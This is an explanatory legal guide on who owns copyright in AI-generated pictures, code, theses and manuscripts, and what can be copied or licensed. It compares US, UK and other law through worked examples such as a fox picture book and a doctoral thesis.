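Copyright does not stop someone from independently creating a work that matches an existing one. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1936), Judge Learned Hand wrote that someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and composed it independently would be its author. By that reasoning, two British users could each own the copyright in nearly identical pictures of a fox. Each could stop people from copying their own picture, but neither could stop the other user from using the other picture. Two American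 users who had each typed one line would own no copyright in either picture, and both users could print either one.

If one user then repaints their fox, they own the repainting and the other user can keep using the original. The answer changes if the second user uploads the first user's picture as a reference, because that is copying. The outcome is less clear if the first user is British and the second user deliberately re-enters the first user's prompt and seed to recreate the picture. The second user would not have copied the file, but a court might decide that they had copied the picture indirectly. Some services make such reuse easy. On Suno, anyone with access to a song can use a "Reuse Prompt" feature, according to its *Community Guidelines* (2025).

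### Using an employer's account

Suppose a designer at a toy company uses the company's ChatGPT account to generate a picture of a fox for a catalogue, then repaints the fox's face and the sky. Under OpenAI's business terms, the toy company, as the business customer, owns the output as between itself and OpenAI. The company also owns the copyright in the repainting, but under the ordinary rule on employees' work rather than OpenAI's terms.

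In the United States, the company owns no copyright in the parts the model generated. The designer's contract would not change this by calling the whole picture a work made for hire, because under *Thaler* a work made for hire must have a human creator. In Britain, the company would probably also own any section 9(3) copyright in the generated parts.

Suppose the designer uses the same account one evening to illustrate a story of their own. OpenAI's contract with the toy company transfers OpenAI's rights, not the designer's. The designer still owns the story unless the employment contract covers such work. The designer would also have the better claim to be the person who arranged for the pictures. But the toy company may control the account and its files, and could discipline the designer for using the account.

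The opposite case, using a personal account for work, is more common. OpenAI's consumer terms make the account holder the owner of the output as between the two of them, but they don't override the employer's rights in what an employee creates on the job. If someone signs up with a work email address, OpenAI may move the account into the employer's business account, and Anthropic may link it to one. The employer's administrator may then be able to read everything in the account. An employee who keeps a novel there could lose access to the drafts without losing the copyright.

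### Delivering AI pictures to a client

A zoo that hires a freelance illustrator to make twelve pictures for a children's guide may ask for a signed assignment of "all copyright in the illustrations". If the illustrator generates all twelve with an AI model and repaints one, an American court would probably find that the assignment transfers only the copyright in the repainting. The zoo could print the other eleven pictures, but it could not stop a rival from printing them too.

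A work-for-hire clause would fail for the same reason, even though such a clause can cover commissioned illustrations. In Britain, the illustrator probably made the necessary arrangements, so the assignment would transfer any section 9(3) copyright to the zoo.

The contract can still decide who bears the loss. If the illustrator promised that the zoo would get exclusive copyright in every picture, the zoo can claim damages if eleven have none. If the illustrator assigned only whatever rights they had, the zoo has probably accepted that risk. The zoo can also have the illustrator promise to disclose any use of AI and not to sell the same pictures to anyone else, but those promises would bind only the illustrator.

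The model provider's terms can also reduce what the client receives. If the illustrator used Midjourney, any copyright the zoo receives is still subject to Midjourney's permanent licence. Midjourney's revenue rule has no provision for freelancers who work for large clients, so an illustrator on a cheaper plan would seem to comply.

### Prompting together

Most American courts require each joint author to contribute something copyright could protect. If two friends take turns typing short prompts for a picture of a fox, there is no copyright for them to share. If one of them also repaints the fox, that friend alone owns the copyright in the painting.

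In Britain, the friends could both be the author under section 9(3) if they arranged the picture together, since singular words in British statutes normally include the plural. They would then need each other's consent to license it. A joint owner in the United States can usually grant a non-exclusive licence alone, but must share the profits.

The provider's assignment probably benefits only the friend who holds the account. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid users to share their accounts, so the other friend has no contract with the company covering what they typed. The two friends can agree in writing how to divide any copyright and income, and that agreement would bind them even if the fox had no copyright.

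Suno's terms also try to settle ownership between strangers when one user remixes another's output. ConductAtlas' *Remix Output Jointly Owned with Remixer* quotes a clause in which users agree that a remix is "a joint work owned jointly and equally" by the user and the remixer, but only "to the extent that copyright vests". The clause can set each user's share of any copyright, but it can't make the remix a joint work if each of them only wrote a prompt. Suno's terms forbid commercial use of remixes, so the two owners could not sell the remix under them.

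### Could the developer be a joint author?

The developer of a model contributes much more to a typical picture than someone who types one line. It chooses the training material, and may tune the model towards a recognisable style or write hidden instructions that apply to every request. The model does nearly all the work when someone types only "a fox", and American courts have left some room for a developer's claim. In *Design Data v. Unigate* (2017), a case about software for drawing steel components, the federal appeals court for the western states accepted that a program's copyright might cover its output if the program "does the lion's share of the work" and the user's role is marginal.

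However, the test also requires the output to reflect the program's own contents, and the developer of an image model did not draw a fox and store it in the software. In *Rearden v. Disney* (2018), a trial court in California rejected a similar claim by the owner of software that captured actors' facial movements for films, because the actors and directors had contributed too much to the result. This reasoning would not defeat a developer's claim against a user who contributed almost nothing, but the developer would still have to identify human expression of its own in the picture.

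The U.S. Copyright Office's view of prompts makes it harder to argue that the developer is an author. If a user's detailed description of a fox conveys only ideas, a developer's general instruction to make attractive pictures surely does too. The developer and the user also haven't collaborated on the picture, and a lack of collaboration ruled out joint authorship in *Acohs*, the Australian data-sheet case.

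A developer's claim is more plausible if its staff drew a fixed set of characters that the software only rearranges, as in the British pool game case. The user's position would then depend on the developer's terms. OpenAI and Anthropic would assign their share to the user, while Google would promise only not to claim it.

A free Suno user would have the least protection. According to Terms.Law, the terms for free users neither assign Suno's rights nor declare that Suno owns every song. If a British court decided that Suno was the recording's producer, a free user who sold the song could face a copyright claim as well as a claim for breach of contract.

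## If no one owns an output, who may copy it, and how is that proved?

Anyone may copy an output without permission or payment, but only in countries where it has no copyright. Copyright still covers whatever a person wrote, drew or arranged around it. In a lawsuit, the person claiming copyright generally has to prove that it exists, and with AI that often means showing how they made the work.

### Copying something that nobody owns

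Guadamuz (2026) reports in *AI has no copyright?* that some people who dislike AI videos have begun telling their makers, "I am going to copy your work because it has no copyright". One target was a video by the AI artist Antrofrog, in which a character fixes several problems with an umbrella to the tune of "Smooth Operator".

These copiers are taking a risk. Guadamuz thinks it likely that many such characters would qualify for copyright, because artists designed them by traditional methods and used AI only to animate them. Viewers cannot tell this from the video, and ignorance is generally no defence to infringement. The output may also contain a third person's work, such as the song. If someone generates a picture of Darth Vader, they may own no copyright in it, but Disney still owns the copyright in the character.

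Copying an unowned picture doesn't make the copier its owner, so the next person can copy it from them. In the United States, the copier usually doesn't have to give credit. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company edited a television series whose copyright had expired and sold it as its own. The Supreme Court held that this did not misstate the origin of the goods under trade mark law. An American rival could therefore print the student's eleven untouched pictures without mentioning the student.

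### When the pictures cross a border

All ten countries apply the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty (Hong Kong does so through China). Each member must give authors from other members the same rights as its own authors, even if the work has no copyright in the country it came from. A picture can therefore have copyright in the UK but not in the US.

Suppose the student lives in Ohio and typed one short prompt for each picture. The eleven pictures have no copyright in the United States, but section 9(3) might give the student copyright in Britain. British law normally protects a foreign work for no longer than its home country does, which would give these pictures no protection. Section 12(7) exempts computer-generated works from that rule, so the pictures could be protected for the full fifty years. No British court seems to have considered such a case, and the student would still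 have to show that the pictures are original.

A British student would have more trouble in America. In *Bridgeman Art Library v. Corel* (1999), a British company sued in New York over its photographs of old paintings. The trial judge used American law to decide whether copyright existed, and held that exact photographs were not original. Section 9(3) would probably not help the student there either. But the duty to register before suing applies only to "United States works", so the student's claim could reach a judge without the U.S. Copyright Office examining it first.

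Importing copies that were printed legally abroad can also infringe copyright. When a rival legally prints the eleven pictures in Ohio and ships them to British bookshops, the importer infringes if it had reason to know that printing them in Britain would have been an infringement.

### Protection without copyright

Several other kinds of legal protection do not require a human author:

| Protection | What it can stop | Main weakness |
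|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets and confidentiality | Employees, contractors or hackers taking material that its owner keeps secret | Ends once the material is public, and allows reverse engineering |
| Contract | A customer breaking a promise not to copy | Does not bind strangers |
| Registered trade mark | A rival using a protected name, logo or character to brand similar goods | Rarely stops anyone from copying a picture inside a book |
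| Passing off | A rival misleading buyers into thinking its goods are the claimant's | The claimant needs an established reputation, and clear labelling may avoid the problem |
| UK database right | Taking a substantial part of a collection that was costly to gather, check or present | Lasts only 15 years and does not reward creating the contents |

In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the European Court of Justice held that investment in finding and checking existing material counts toward the database right, but investment in creating new material does not. A company might therefore qualify if it has a model collect ten thousand recipes from old cookbooks, but probably not if the model invents them.

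These protections are of little use for a picture book once it is on sale. Secrecy is much more useful for software, because a company can let people use a program without showing them its source code, the instructions that programmers read and edit.

After the source code of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, leaked in 2026, the company sent notices asking websites to take down copies. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Will Anthropic stop boasting its 100% vibe coded computer programs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's product chief, Mike Krieger, as saying that Claude's products were "being entirely written by Claude". If that was true of all 512,000 leaked lines, they might have no copyright, which American takedown notices of this kind depend on. However, Krieger's remark is weak evidence about any particular file, and Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*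 notes that the law has not settled how much human input is enough for copyright.

### How much code AI writes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 25 per cent in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*, 2026). Guadamuz cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman as claiming roughly 80 per cent. Microsoft's Satya Nadella gave a figure of 20 to 30 per cent in early 2025, which is probably out of date. Ducellier (2026), reporting on the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, wrote that Claude now writes 90 per cent of its own code.

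These companies all sell AI, and their figures do not describe the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that nobody has measured the share of AI-generated code across the industry. It also reports a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of their code in 2025. That figure could include code that a person largely wrote with AI assistance.

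### Has the software industry lost its copyright?

Guadamuz argues that if AI-generated work has no copyright, then one of the world's most profitable industries is "now in the public domain". He sees two ways forward, either accepting that much software is unprotected or changing the law, but then raises the possibility that existing law can already protect it. O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote* notes that no court has yet applied the human authorship requirement to code from an AI coding tool, so neither view has been tested directly.

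The idea that much of this code is unprotected has some merit. Google's engineers approve the code that AI generates, but approving code is not the same as writing it. The U.S. Copyright Office makes a similar argument about Jason Allen's choice of a Midjourney image. Australia's *Acohs* case, in which a system generated code that nobody had written, also supports this idea.

An industry whose new code is 75 per cent AI-generated has lost less than 75 per cent of its copyright, because people wrote most of its older code. Someone who pirates a whole program also copies its human-written parts, and so infringes. The bigger danger is a rival who takes only the AI-written modules. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), an American appeals court set aside the unprotected elements of a program before comparing the rest with the defendant's program. A court would presumably set aside AI-written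 code in the same way, which could leave little to compare. Jahner (2026), writing for Bloomberg Law, calls software's copyright protection "already flimsy".

Edward Lee, the law professor who supported Allen, has a theory that would give AI-written programs more protection. He argues in *Vibe Coding Authorship* that people who describe a program in ordinary language and have a model write it ("vibe coding") qualify as its authors if they creatively select and arrange its elements, including its modules and overall structure. This is close to how the Copyright Office treated *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, so it would not require new law. However, it would protect the structure and not the code inside each module, and American courts do not protect a structure that efficiency dictates.

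Existing law looks more favourable to a claim of authorship in South Africa, where the author of a computer program is whoever exercised control over its making. In *Haupt v Brewers Marketing Intelligence* (2006), the Supreme Court of Appeal treated a man who had directed a programmer's work as the program's author. An engineer who supervises a model could make a similar argument, although the program would still have to be original. In Britain, the engineer or the employer could rely on section 9(3). Guadamuz's more optimistic possibility is therefore plausible in Britain and South Africa, but harder to defend in the United States.

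### Agents that work for hours

AI agents widen this difference. Pichai described Google's way of working as "truly agentic", with engineers supervising teams of autonomous agents instead of prompting a model for each piece of code.

An engineer might ask an agent for a billing system and get back forty thousand lines of working code. If the agent divided the system into modules, decided how they exchange data and wrote the tests, the engineer selected and arranged very little, and even Lee's theory may not support a copyright claim. The claim would be stronger if the engineer had designed the structure first and given the agent one module at a time. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), a guide from the Free Software Foundation Europe, recommends roughly this approach.

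In Britain, the engineer's one instruction might still count as making the necessary arrangements, because nobody else asked for the billing system. The employer could then own the copyright in code that any American competitor is free to copy.

### Open-source licences

Open-source licences let anyone use and change a program on certain conditions. Some, called copyleft licences, require anyone who distributes a changed version to release its source code on the same terms. These conditions work because distributing the program without permission would infringe copyright. If the code has no copyright, nobody needs permission to distribute it. The Free Software Foundation Europe concludes that nobody has the right to apply licence terms to such code.

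The law professor Clark Asay calls AI-generated software "artificial code". In *Artificial Code*, he finds it ironic that open-source programs supplied much of the training material for AI models that now threaten open-source licences.

Contract law is a weak substitute for copyright. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a widely used copyleft licence, treats distributing a program as acceptance of its terms, on the reasoning that nothing else permits distribution. That reasoning fails if anyone may copy the code without permission. A project could make people click "I agree" before downloading, but that agreement could not bind someone who got the code from a friend.

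Projects under permissive licences would lose little, because those licences mainly require users to keep the copyright notice. A copyleft project that people have written over many years would also lose little, because the code they wrote is still under copyright. Copyleft is weakest for a new project that a model wrote almost entirely.

ArtCraft, a free set of creative apps, may be an example of software with code that no one owns. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes reports that the developer Brandon Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to help recreate seven of Adobe's programs. The project describes the apps as clean-room versions, built from public specifications and observation of Adobe's software, without copying its code. If so, Adobe probably has no copyright claim, because copyright does not protect what a program does. But if Claude wrote most of ArtCraft's code with little direction,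 Adobe could copy that code into Photoshop and ignore the open-source licence. Guadamuz notes that it is not yet clear how much direction Thomas gave.

### Who has to prove what

In the United States, a claimant has to prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. If the claimant registered early, the defendant has to rebut the presumption that the copyright is valid, and evidence of how the claimant made the work may be enough.

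Under section 104 of the British 1988 Act, a court presumes that the person named as author on published copies is the author, unless the defendant proves otherwise. If the author is alive, the court does not also presume that the work is original. Canadian courts go further. If the defendant disputes that copyright exists, they presume that it does, even if the work is unregistered. Australian courts presume that copyright exists only if the defendant does not dispute it.

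Section 9(3) also gives British claimants a fallback argument. The student could claim to be the pictures' ordinary author or, failing that, argue that the pictures are computer-generated and that the student made the arrangements needed to create them. Proving that AI made the pictures might therefore only shorten the copyright in Britain, but it could defeat the claim in the United States.

Whoever formally bears the burden of proof, the claimant is usually the only person who knows how they made the work. Once the defendant produces some sign of AI use, such as an interview in which the claimant praises Midjourney, a claimant who has kept no records may struggle to rebut it.

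### What drafts and prompts are worth

Dated sketches, handwritten pages and successive versions of a file are good evidence because they show a person making the expression. Prompts are less reliable. In Singapore, the Ministry of Law's proposed list includes detailed prompts as possible support for a claim. In the United States, a complete record of prompts might prove only that the user supplied ideas and a model produced the expression. A Munich court dismissed a claim to three AI-generated logos, but according to FSFE it accepted that a user's progressive attempts could lead to an output reflecting the user's personality. On that view, a useful record would show what the user changed after seeing each version.

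Programmers keep detailed histories of their code, but these normally show who saved a change, not whether a person or a model wrote it. FSFE cites advice from the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American open-source charity, that contributors should record which AI system they used, its version and how it helped. This record gives an honest programmer useful evidence, but it may also show a rival which lines to copy.

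Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that some companies have responded by documenting engineers' contributions, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets. FSFE warns that others may feel pressure to hide their use of AI, partly because it is "next to impossible" to tell accurately whether a particular line of code came from a model.

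### Why detectors are weak evidence

AI-text detectors look for statistical patterns that are more common in models' writing than in people's. They can mistake human writing for AI output and AI output for human writing, and OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because it was not accurate enough.

Even a fairly accurate detector can mislead a court. Suppose one flags 90 per cent of AI-written passages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. Out of 1,000 passages, 100 of them AI-written, it would flag 90 AI passages and 45 human ones, so a third of the flagged passages would be human work. That share depends on what proportion of the passages are AI-written, which a judge is unlikely to know.

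Even a perfect detector couldn't show what a person contributed to a text. A novelist may have written a paragraph and asked a model to polish it, or chosen and rearranged sentences that a model wrote, as Elisa Shupe did. A detector's score may give a defendant a reason to ask for the drafts, but it shouldn't decide the case.

### Defendants who say that AI did it

In the Chinese case *Tencent v Yinxun* (2019), the defendant had copied an article by Tencent's Dreamwriter software and argued that AI-generated works have no human author and are in the public domain. The Shenzhen court rejected this defence because the article reflected choices that Tencent's team had made, according to TechnoLlama's *What’s going on with AI copyright authorship*.

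No court in the ten countries is known to have decided an infringement case on this defence. In the American case *Vedros v. Sterling Group*, a puppy seller tried a different argument. It had put a photographer's picture of a dog on a weighing scale above a blog post about canine obesity, and argued that the picture had no meaningful commercial value because AI could have generated something similar. Reed Smith's *This is not the defense you're looking for* reports that Chief Judge Matthew Brann rejected this argument in May 2026, observing that on the same logic the seller might "sculpt Michaelangelo's David". The seller did not allege that AI had made the photograph, so the case does not show what would happen if a defendant proved that.

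A defendant who alleges that AI made the work will want the claimant's records. The closest ruling so far is from the lawsuit in which Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. accuse Midjourney of copying their characters. Midjourney demanded documents about the studios' own use of AI, along with every prompt they had tried while preparing their complaints. It wanted this material to support its defences of fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying, and unclean hands, which concerns a claimant's own misconduct, not to show that AI had made the studios' films.

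On 15 June 2026, the magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce documents showing where they had approved AI for consumer-facing images or videos featuring the works in the lawsuit. They also had to disclose their development of AI tools, but only for that purpose. The judge let them withhold prompts they had tried but not used in the complaints, because these would reveal their lawyers' thinking, as *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) explains. Midjourney argued that its terms make prompts public by default, but the judge held that using the service had not waived the protection. The district judge has since questioned the limits on what the studios must disclose about developing AI, according to Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case*.

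The order would be a poor guide if a defendant disputed authorship, because a studio's internal use of AI to design a character would be directly relevant even if consumers never saw the early images. The protection for lawyers' prompts would not help much either, because an illustrator prompting for a picture is not preparing for a lawsuit. If the student sued over the eleven pictures in the United States, the rival could probably demand the prompts, and a court might hold it against the student if they had been deleted.

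## Does a student own an essay or thesis written with AI?

A student usually owns the copyright in the parts of an essay or thesis they wrote themselves, even if they broke their university's rules on AI. They may not own the parts a model wrote, and in the United States they generally don't own text or pictures they got just by prompting. University rules determine whether a student may submit AI-generated material and what they have to disclose about it, but not whether copyright exists in it.

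### Ownership, permission and acknowledgement

Suppose the student with the picture book submits it for an illustration degree in the United States. If the course allows AI-generated pictures, the student can submit the eleven pictures even though nobody owns the copyright in them. If the course bans them, the student could fail but would still own the copyright in the story. Acknowledging the AI model would not give the student copyright in the pictures or excuse breaking the ban.

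University guidance sometimes conflates these questions. *Guidance on the Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Business School at Bishop Grosseteste University in England, says, "As soon as AI rewords something, this work is no longer your own". This may be a reasonable rule for marking, but it doesn't determine who owns the copyright. If a model rewords one sentence of a dissertation, the student has broken the school's rule but still owns the copyright in the rest.

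Permission can also change from one assignment to the next. The University of Oxford's *AI use in summative assessment* requires whoever sets an assessment to tell students whether and how they may use AI, and treats going further as cheating. A tutor could ask students to generate an essay from a single prompt and then criticise it. In the United States, each student would own the copyright in their criticism, but nobody would own copyright in the essay.

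Plagiarism also differs from copyright infringement. Someone who pastes a paragraph that nobody owns into an essay does not infringe copyright but may still commit plagiarism. In *Generative AI, UK Copyright and Open Licences*, Johnson (2024) therefore advises academics to cite public domain works even though copyright law lets them copy freely.

### Who owns student work

Employers own most of what their employees write at work, but a student is not normally the university's employee. In New Zealand, the University of Auckland's *Intellectual Property* (2025) calls the student the "first owner of copyright" in a thesis. The University of Oxford "generally does not claim ownership of copyright created by students", according to its *Intellectual property* page. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has generally left thesis copyright with its students since 2023. To get the degree,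 students must give MIT an irrevocable licence to publish the thesis, according to MIT Libraries' *MIT Specifications for Thesis Preparation*.

Students with a university job are the main exception. If a doctoral student writes a program for the laboratory as a paid research assistant, the university normally owns it. Under its *Intellectual Property* policy, MIT also claims most software described in a thesis, so a student there may own the chapter that explains a program but not the program itself.

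Auckland warns that an outside funder will usually require some ownership of what the project produces, and says students must have the chance to take independent legal advice before they sign. Partly because of sponsored research, Carnegie Mellon University Libraries' *Thesis and Dissertation Submission* guide says only that students "most likely" own their dissertations.

A few universities instead own some students' work by default. Under the University of Bradford's *Intellectual Property Policy*, the university will "in the first instance, own any intellectual property" that postgraduate research students create during their studies, though it may assign the rights back. When Sheffield Hallam University takes ownership, it calculates the student's share of any income as if the student were an employee, under its *Ownership of Student Work Regulations* (2026).

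A student has to sign something to transfer copyright in Britain or the United States, so a policy on a website is not enough. MIT's policy states that the people it covers "hereby irrevocably assign" their rights whether or not they sign its separate agreement. Unless the student is an employee, that wording probably transfers copyright only if it is backed by an enrolment form or another signed document.

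Students who have signed may find it hard to challenge the agreement. In *Oxford University Innovation v Oxford Nanoimaging* (2022), the university claimed more than £700,000 in royalties from a spin-out company. According to the law firm Shakespeare Martineau, the company argued that Oxford's claim to doctoral students' inventions was too unfair to be enforceable, but the High Court disagreed. The case was about patents, but it would also matter in a copyright dispute because, according to Brabners' *University intellectual property ownership*, it was the first to examine whether consumer law applies to these contracts.

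Under an older phrase in its statute, the University of Oxford claims "works generated by computer hardware or software owned or operated by the University". Oxford now gives every student a ChatGPT account, but the phrase probably doesn't cover what students generate with it, since OpenAI owns and runs the model. Oxford also gives up any claim to copyright in theses, except for software and databases that might have commercial value. A student who ran an image model on one of Oxford's own computers, for something other than a thesis, would have more reason to check whether the university owns the output.

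### What universities let students do

The University of Oxford's *Generative AI Use for PGR Summative Assessment* lets research students correct spelling and grammar with AI without declaring it. They may also use AI-written code if they declare it and the code is not the main output of the project. They may not use AI to write any part of a chapter, or to produce "plots or data visualisations directly from prompts", because such tools can alter or invent data.

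The University of Birmingham's *Guidance on the use of GenAI for thesis writing* is stricter than Oxford's policy. Students must declare even light proofreading by AI and may not have it rewrite their code. If an Oxford student and a Birmingham student used AI in the same way, they would own the same copyright in their work, but the Birmingham student might have committed misconduct.

In Ireland, Dublin City University's *Guidance for Doctoral Students and Supervisors on Reporting Use of Gen AI* (2025) requires students to declare in their thesis any generative AI tools they used and for what purpose. Since September 2026, the University of Auckland's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Doctoral Research Guidelines* have required supervisors to explicitly approve any use. The University of Northern Colorado's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bans AI-generated text, images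 and tables from theses unless an exception applies, such as permission under a department's own policy. The University at Buffalo's *AI Use in Dissertations, Theses and Capstones* required every master's and doctoral programme to publish its own rules by autumn 2026.

### A thesis about foxes

Suppose a doctoral student studies how foxes cross a ring road. The student works out the argument and writes a full draft, then has a model rewrite the prose. The model also draws a cutaway picture of a fox's den from a short prompt, turns a spreadsheet of crossings into a graph, and writes the code for the statistics.

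Nobody owns the argument, because it is an idea. Wilfrid Laurier University's *Ownership of Student Created Intellectual Property*, a Canadian policy, makes the same point about advances in theory. Another researcher may restate the argument in different words, although academic custom requires a citation. The student's draft is expression, and the student owns its copyright in both the United States and the United Kingdom.

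How much of the student's copyright in the draft carries over to the final thesis depends on what the model changed. If the model only corrects a spelling mistake in a sentence, the sentence is still the student's. The U.S. Copyright Office wrote in its 2025 report that when AI merely assists an author, "its use does not change the copyrightability of the output" (quoted in The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*). A British court would almost certainly agree.

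The model might instead produce, "Urban foxes concentrate their road crossings in periods of low traffic." This sentence keeps the finding but drops the commuters, the timetable and the bus. The student still owns the copyright in the draft, but in the United States cannot use it to stop someone from copying the new sentence.

A whole chapter is harder to judge than one sentence. The rewritten version might keep the student's examples, their order and a few striking phrases. American copyright can cover these, much as it covered the parts of Kashtanova's drawing that remained visible in *Rose Enigma*. But academic chapters often follow an order that their subject or discipline requires, and copyright doesn't protect that order. No court is known to have decided how much of a draft must remain after a model rewrites it for the student to have copyright in the result.

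In British law, section 9(3) might give the student copyright in the model's sentences, since the student supplied the draft and asked for the new version. But it applies only to a work with no human author, and a chapter that keeps some of the student's expression arguably has one. The model's sentences could then have no copyright at all, because the student didn't write them and section 9(3) wouldn't apply. A court could avoid this by treating the draft and the model's additions as separate works, but that would be awkward if they were mixed together in every paragraph.

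British students get inconsistent advice on material generated by prompting AI. The University of Kent's *Copyright* page gives "the person who writes the prompts" as an example of an author under section 9(3), then describes purely prompted content as "generally not protectable by copyright in the UK". Both statements can be true if the content fails the originality test, but the second makes the law sound more settled than it is. Johnson is less sure than Kent that the prompter is the author, but more open to the idea that the output could meet the originality requirement.

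A plain bar chart of how many foxes crossed a road each night might have no copyright, even if the student drew it by hand instead of using AI. Nobody can own the numbers themselves, but a student who designed an unusual layout for the chart could own that design.

| Part of the thesis | United States | United Kingdom | Oxford's rules for theses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft with light corrections | The student's | The student's | Allowed, with no need to declare the corrections |
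| Chapters the model rewrote | The student's where the draft's expression survives; otherwise no copyright | The same, but section 9(3) might cover the rest | Probably banned |
| Picture of the den | No copyright | Perhaps the student's, under section 9(3) | The student must not present it as their own |
| Graph of the crossings | Probably none | Probably none, or very narrow protection | Banned if it came directly from a prompt |
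| Code for the statistics | Probably none, unless the student designed its structure or rewrote it | Perhaps the student's, under section 9(3) | Allowed if declared |

The student can therefore submit the code more easily than any other part, but in the United States it is one of the parts they are least likely to own. They probably own something in the rewritten chapters but may not be allowed to submit them.

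### Declarations of authorship

Oxford's research students declare that a thesis is "entirely [your] own work, except where otherwise indicated". Dublin City University's students also confirm that they have "conformed to the regulations on the use and declaration of Gen AI". These are promises to the university about who did the work. A student can lose the degree for making a false declaration, but it does not cancel the copyright in what the student wrote or create any in what the model generated.

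A British student could be the legal author of the den picture under section 9(3) and still have to tell an examiner that an AI model generated it.

The safest way to declare AI use is to be specific. Birmingham asks for the name of the tool, what the student told it to do, and confirmation that it did no more than that. Oxford also asks for the tool's version and company. Since Trinity Term 2026, it has required a statement on AI use straight after the abstract.

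Students also need to be careful with copyright labels. The title page of an MIT thesis must have a notice naming the copyright owner, which a reader could easily take to cover every figure. Students who deposit a thesis at the University of Worcester must label every image, graph and table with its creator or copyright owner. An AI-generated picture that nobody owns is hard to label this way. The label "Generated with ChatGPT from the author's prompt; no copyright claimed" would at least be accurate.

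### Depositing the thesis under an open licence

Many students put their thesis online under a standard Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse a work on conditions such as crediting the author. As with open-source licences, these conditions depend on copyright. The Creative Commons organisation advises that a licence on a work made with AI applies to what the person contributed, even if the rest has no copyright.

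Even if the fox thesis carries a licence that forbids commercial use, an American company could print the den picture on a mug. In Britain, the same company might need permission. A reader can't know this unless the student labels the picture.

For material with little human creativity, Creative Commons recommends CC0, a tool for giving up whatever rights someone has. CC0 suits the den picture because it works whether or not the student owns any copyright in it. The student could use CC0 for the picture and an ordinary licence for the text. For the code, Creative Commons' *CC0 FAQ* advises against the ordinary licences but accepts CC0 or an open-source licence.

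Students should also check that they hold the rights before putting a thesis under an open licence. If Bradford or a sponsor owns the copyright, they need permission. MIT Libraries warn that a Creative Commons licence is "very difficult to remove once published".

### Publishing it later

A student who wants to turn the thesis into a book can offer a publisher exclusive rights only in the parts that have copyright, subject to any licence already granted. MIT will restrict online access to a doctoral thesis for up to 24 months if the student can document that its availability is preventing publication of the book. Journals' rules on AI may be stricter than the university's.

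A student who has published a chapter in a journal and assigned the copyright to the publisher may need the publisher's permission to include the chapter in the thesis. Having an AI model paraphrase the chapter is not a safe way to avoid needing permission.

Uploading a draft thesis to a chatbot does not end the copyright in it, although Birmingham warns that doing so could put the thesis "into the public domain prior to publication". Uploading does put confidentiality at risk, which could matter a great deal for a patent.

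### Group work

Suppose Amina, Ben and Chloe write a report together in the United States. Amina writes the methods, Ben prompts a model for the literature review and changes nothing, and Chloe rewrites the conclusion all three had discussed. Copyright protects what Amina and Chloe wrote, but probably not Ben's review, so he is unlikely to be a joint author, even if all three get the same mark. In Britain, he might own the review separately under section 9(3).

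University policies can give more people a share of ownership. At Wilfrid Laurier, students jointly own their work with everyone who made a "significant intellectual or creative contribution", which could include someone who supplied ideas but wrote nothing. A policy like that might give Ben a share in the others' work if the students had validly agreed to it, but it could not create copyright in his literature review. If all three sign a single declaration of authorship, Amina and Chloe are vouching for how Ben produced his review.

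## What can a publisher buy when a manuscript contains AI-generated material?

A publisher can buy exclusive rights only in the parts of a manuscript that have copyright. If a model wrote one chapter of a novel from a prompt, an American publisher can print that chapter and forbid the author by contract to sell it elsewhere, but it cannot stop a rival who never signed the contract from printing it too.

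Publishers make money from books that nobody owns. Anyone may print *Pride and Prejudice*, and many companies do, but they compete with each other's editions and have no reason to pay a large advance for the text.

### The grant of rights

In most contracts for general-interest books, the author keeps the copyright and gives the publisher an exclusive licence. In the United States and Britain, an exclusive licensee can sue infringers. If the contract allows it, the publisher can also sell translation, audio or film rights to other companies.

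An American publisher that buys the student's picture book gets exclusive rights in the story, the painting on the twelfth picture and probably the arrangement of the pages. It gets no exclusive rights in the other eleven pictures, so a rival could sell them as posters. A toy company would also have little reason to pay for a copyright licence to make a toy fox, because it could copy the fox from those pictures for free.

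A contract for "world rights" can therefore give the publisher different rights in different countries. In Britain, the publisher might get exclusive rights to the eleven pictures too, under section 9(3). Contracts often run for the full term of copyright. The publisher's rights to the pictures would then end fifty years after the student generated them, and its rights to the story would end seventy years after the student's death.

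### The warranty of originality

In publishing contracts, authors normally warrant that a book is original and that they are its sole author, which makes them liable if either promise is false. The Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*, from the main American writers' organisation, argues that "original" means the same in these contracts as in copyright law, so a human must have created the text. On that reading, a publisher may be able to cancel the whole contract if the book contains more than a minimal amount of AI-generated text and the author did not disclose it. Taking a whole plotline or set of characters from a model may also breach the warranty, even if the author wrote every sentence.

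This reading is persuasive for a recent American contract but weaker for one signed before 2022, when the parties may have meant only that the author had not copied the book from somebody else. British authors have a further argument. The Scottish law firm BTO, in *AI, authorship, and risk management*, thinks that a writer who prompts a model would be the author of the result under section 9(3). Such a writer could reasonably claim to be the sole author, although it would still be uncertain whether the text was original.

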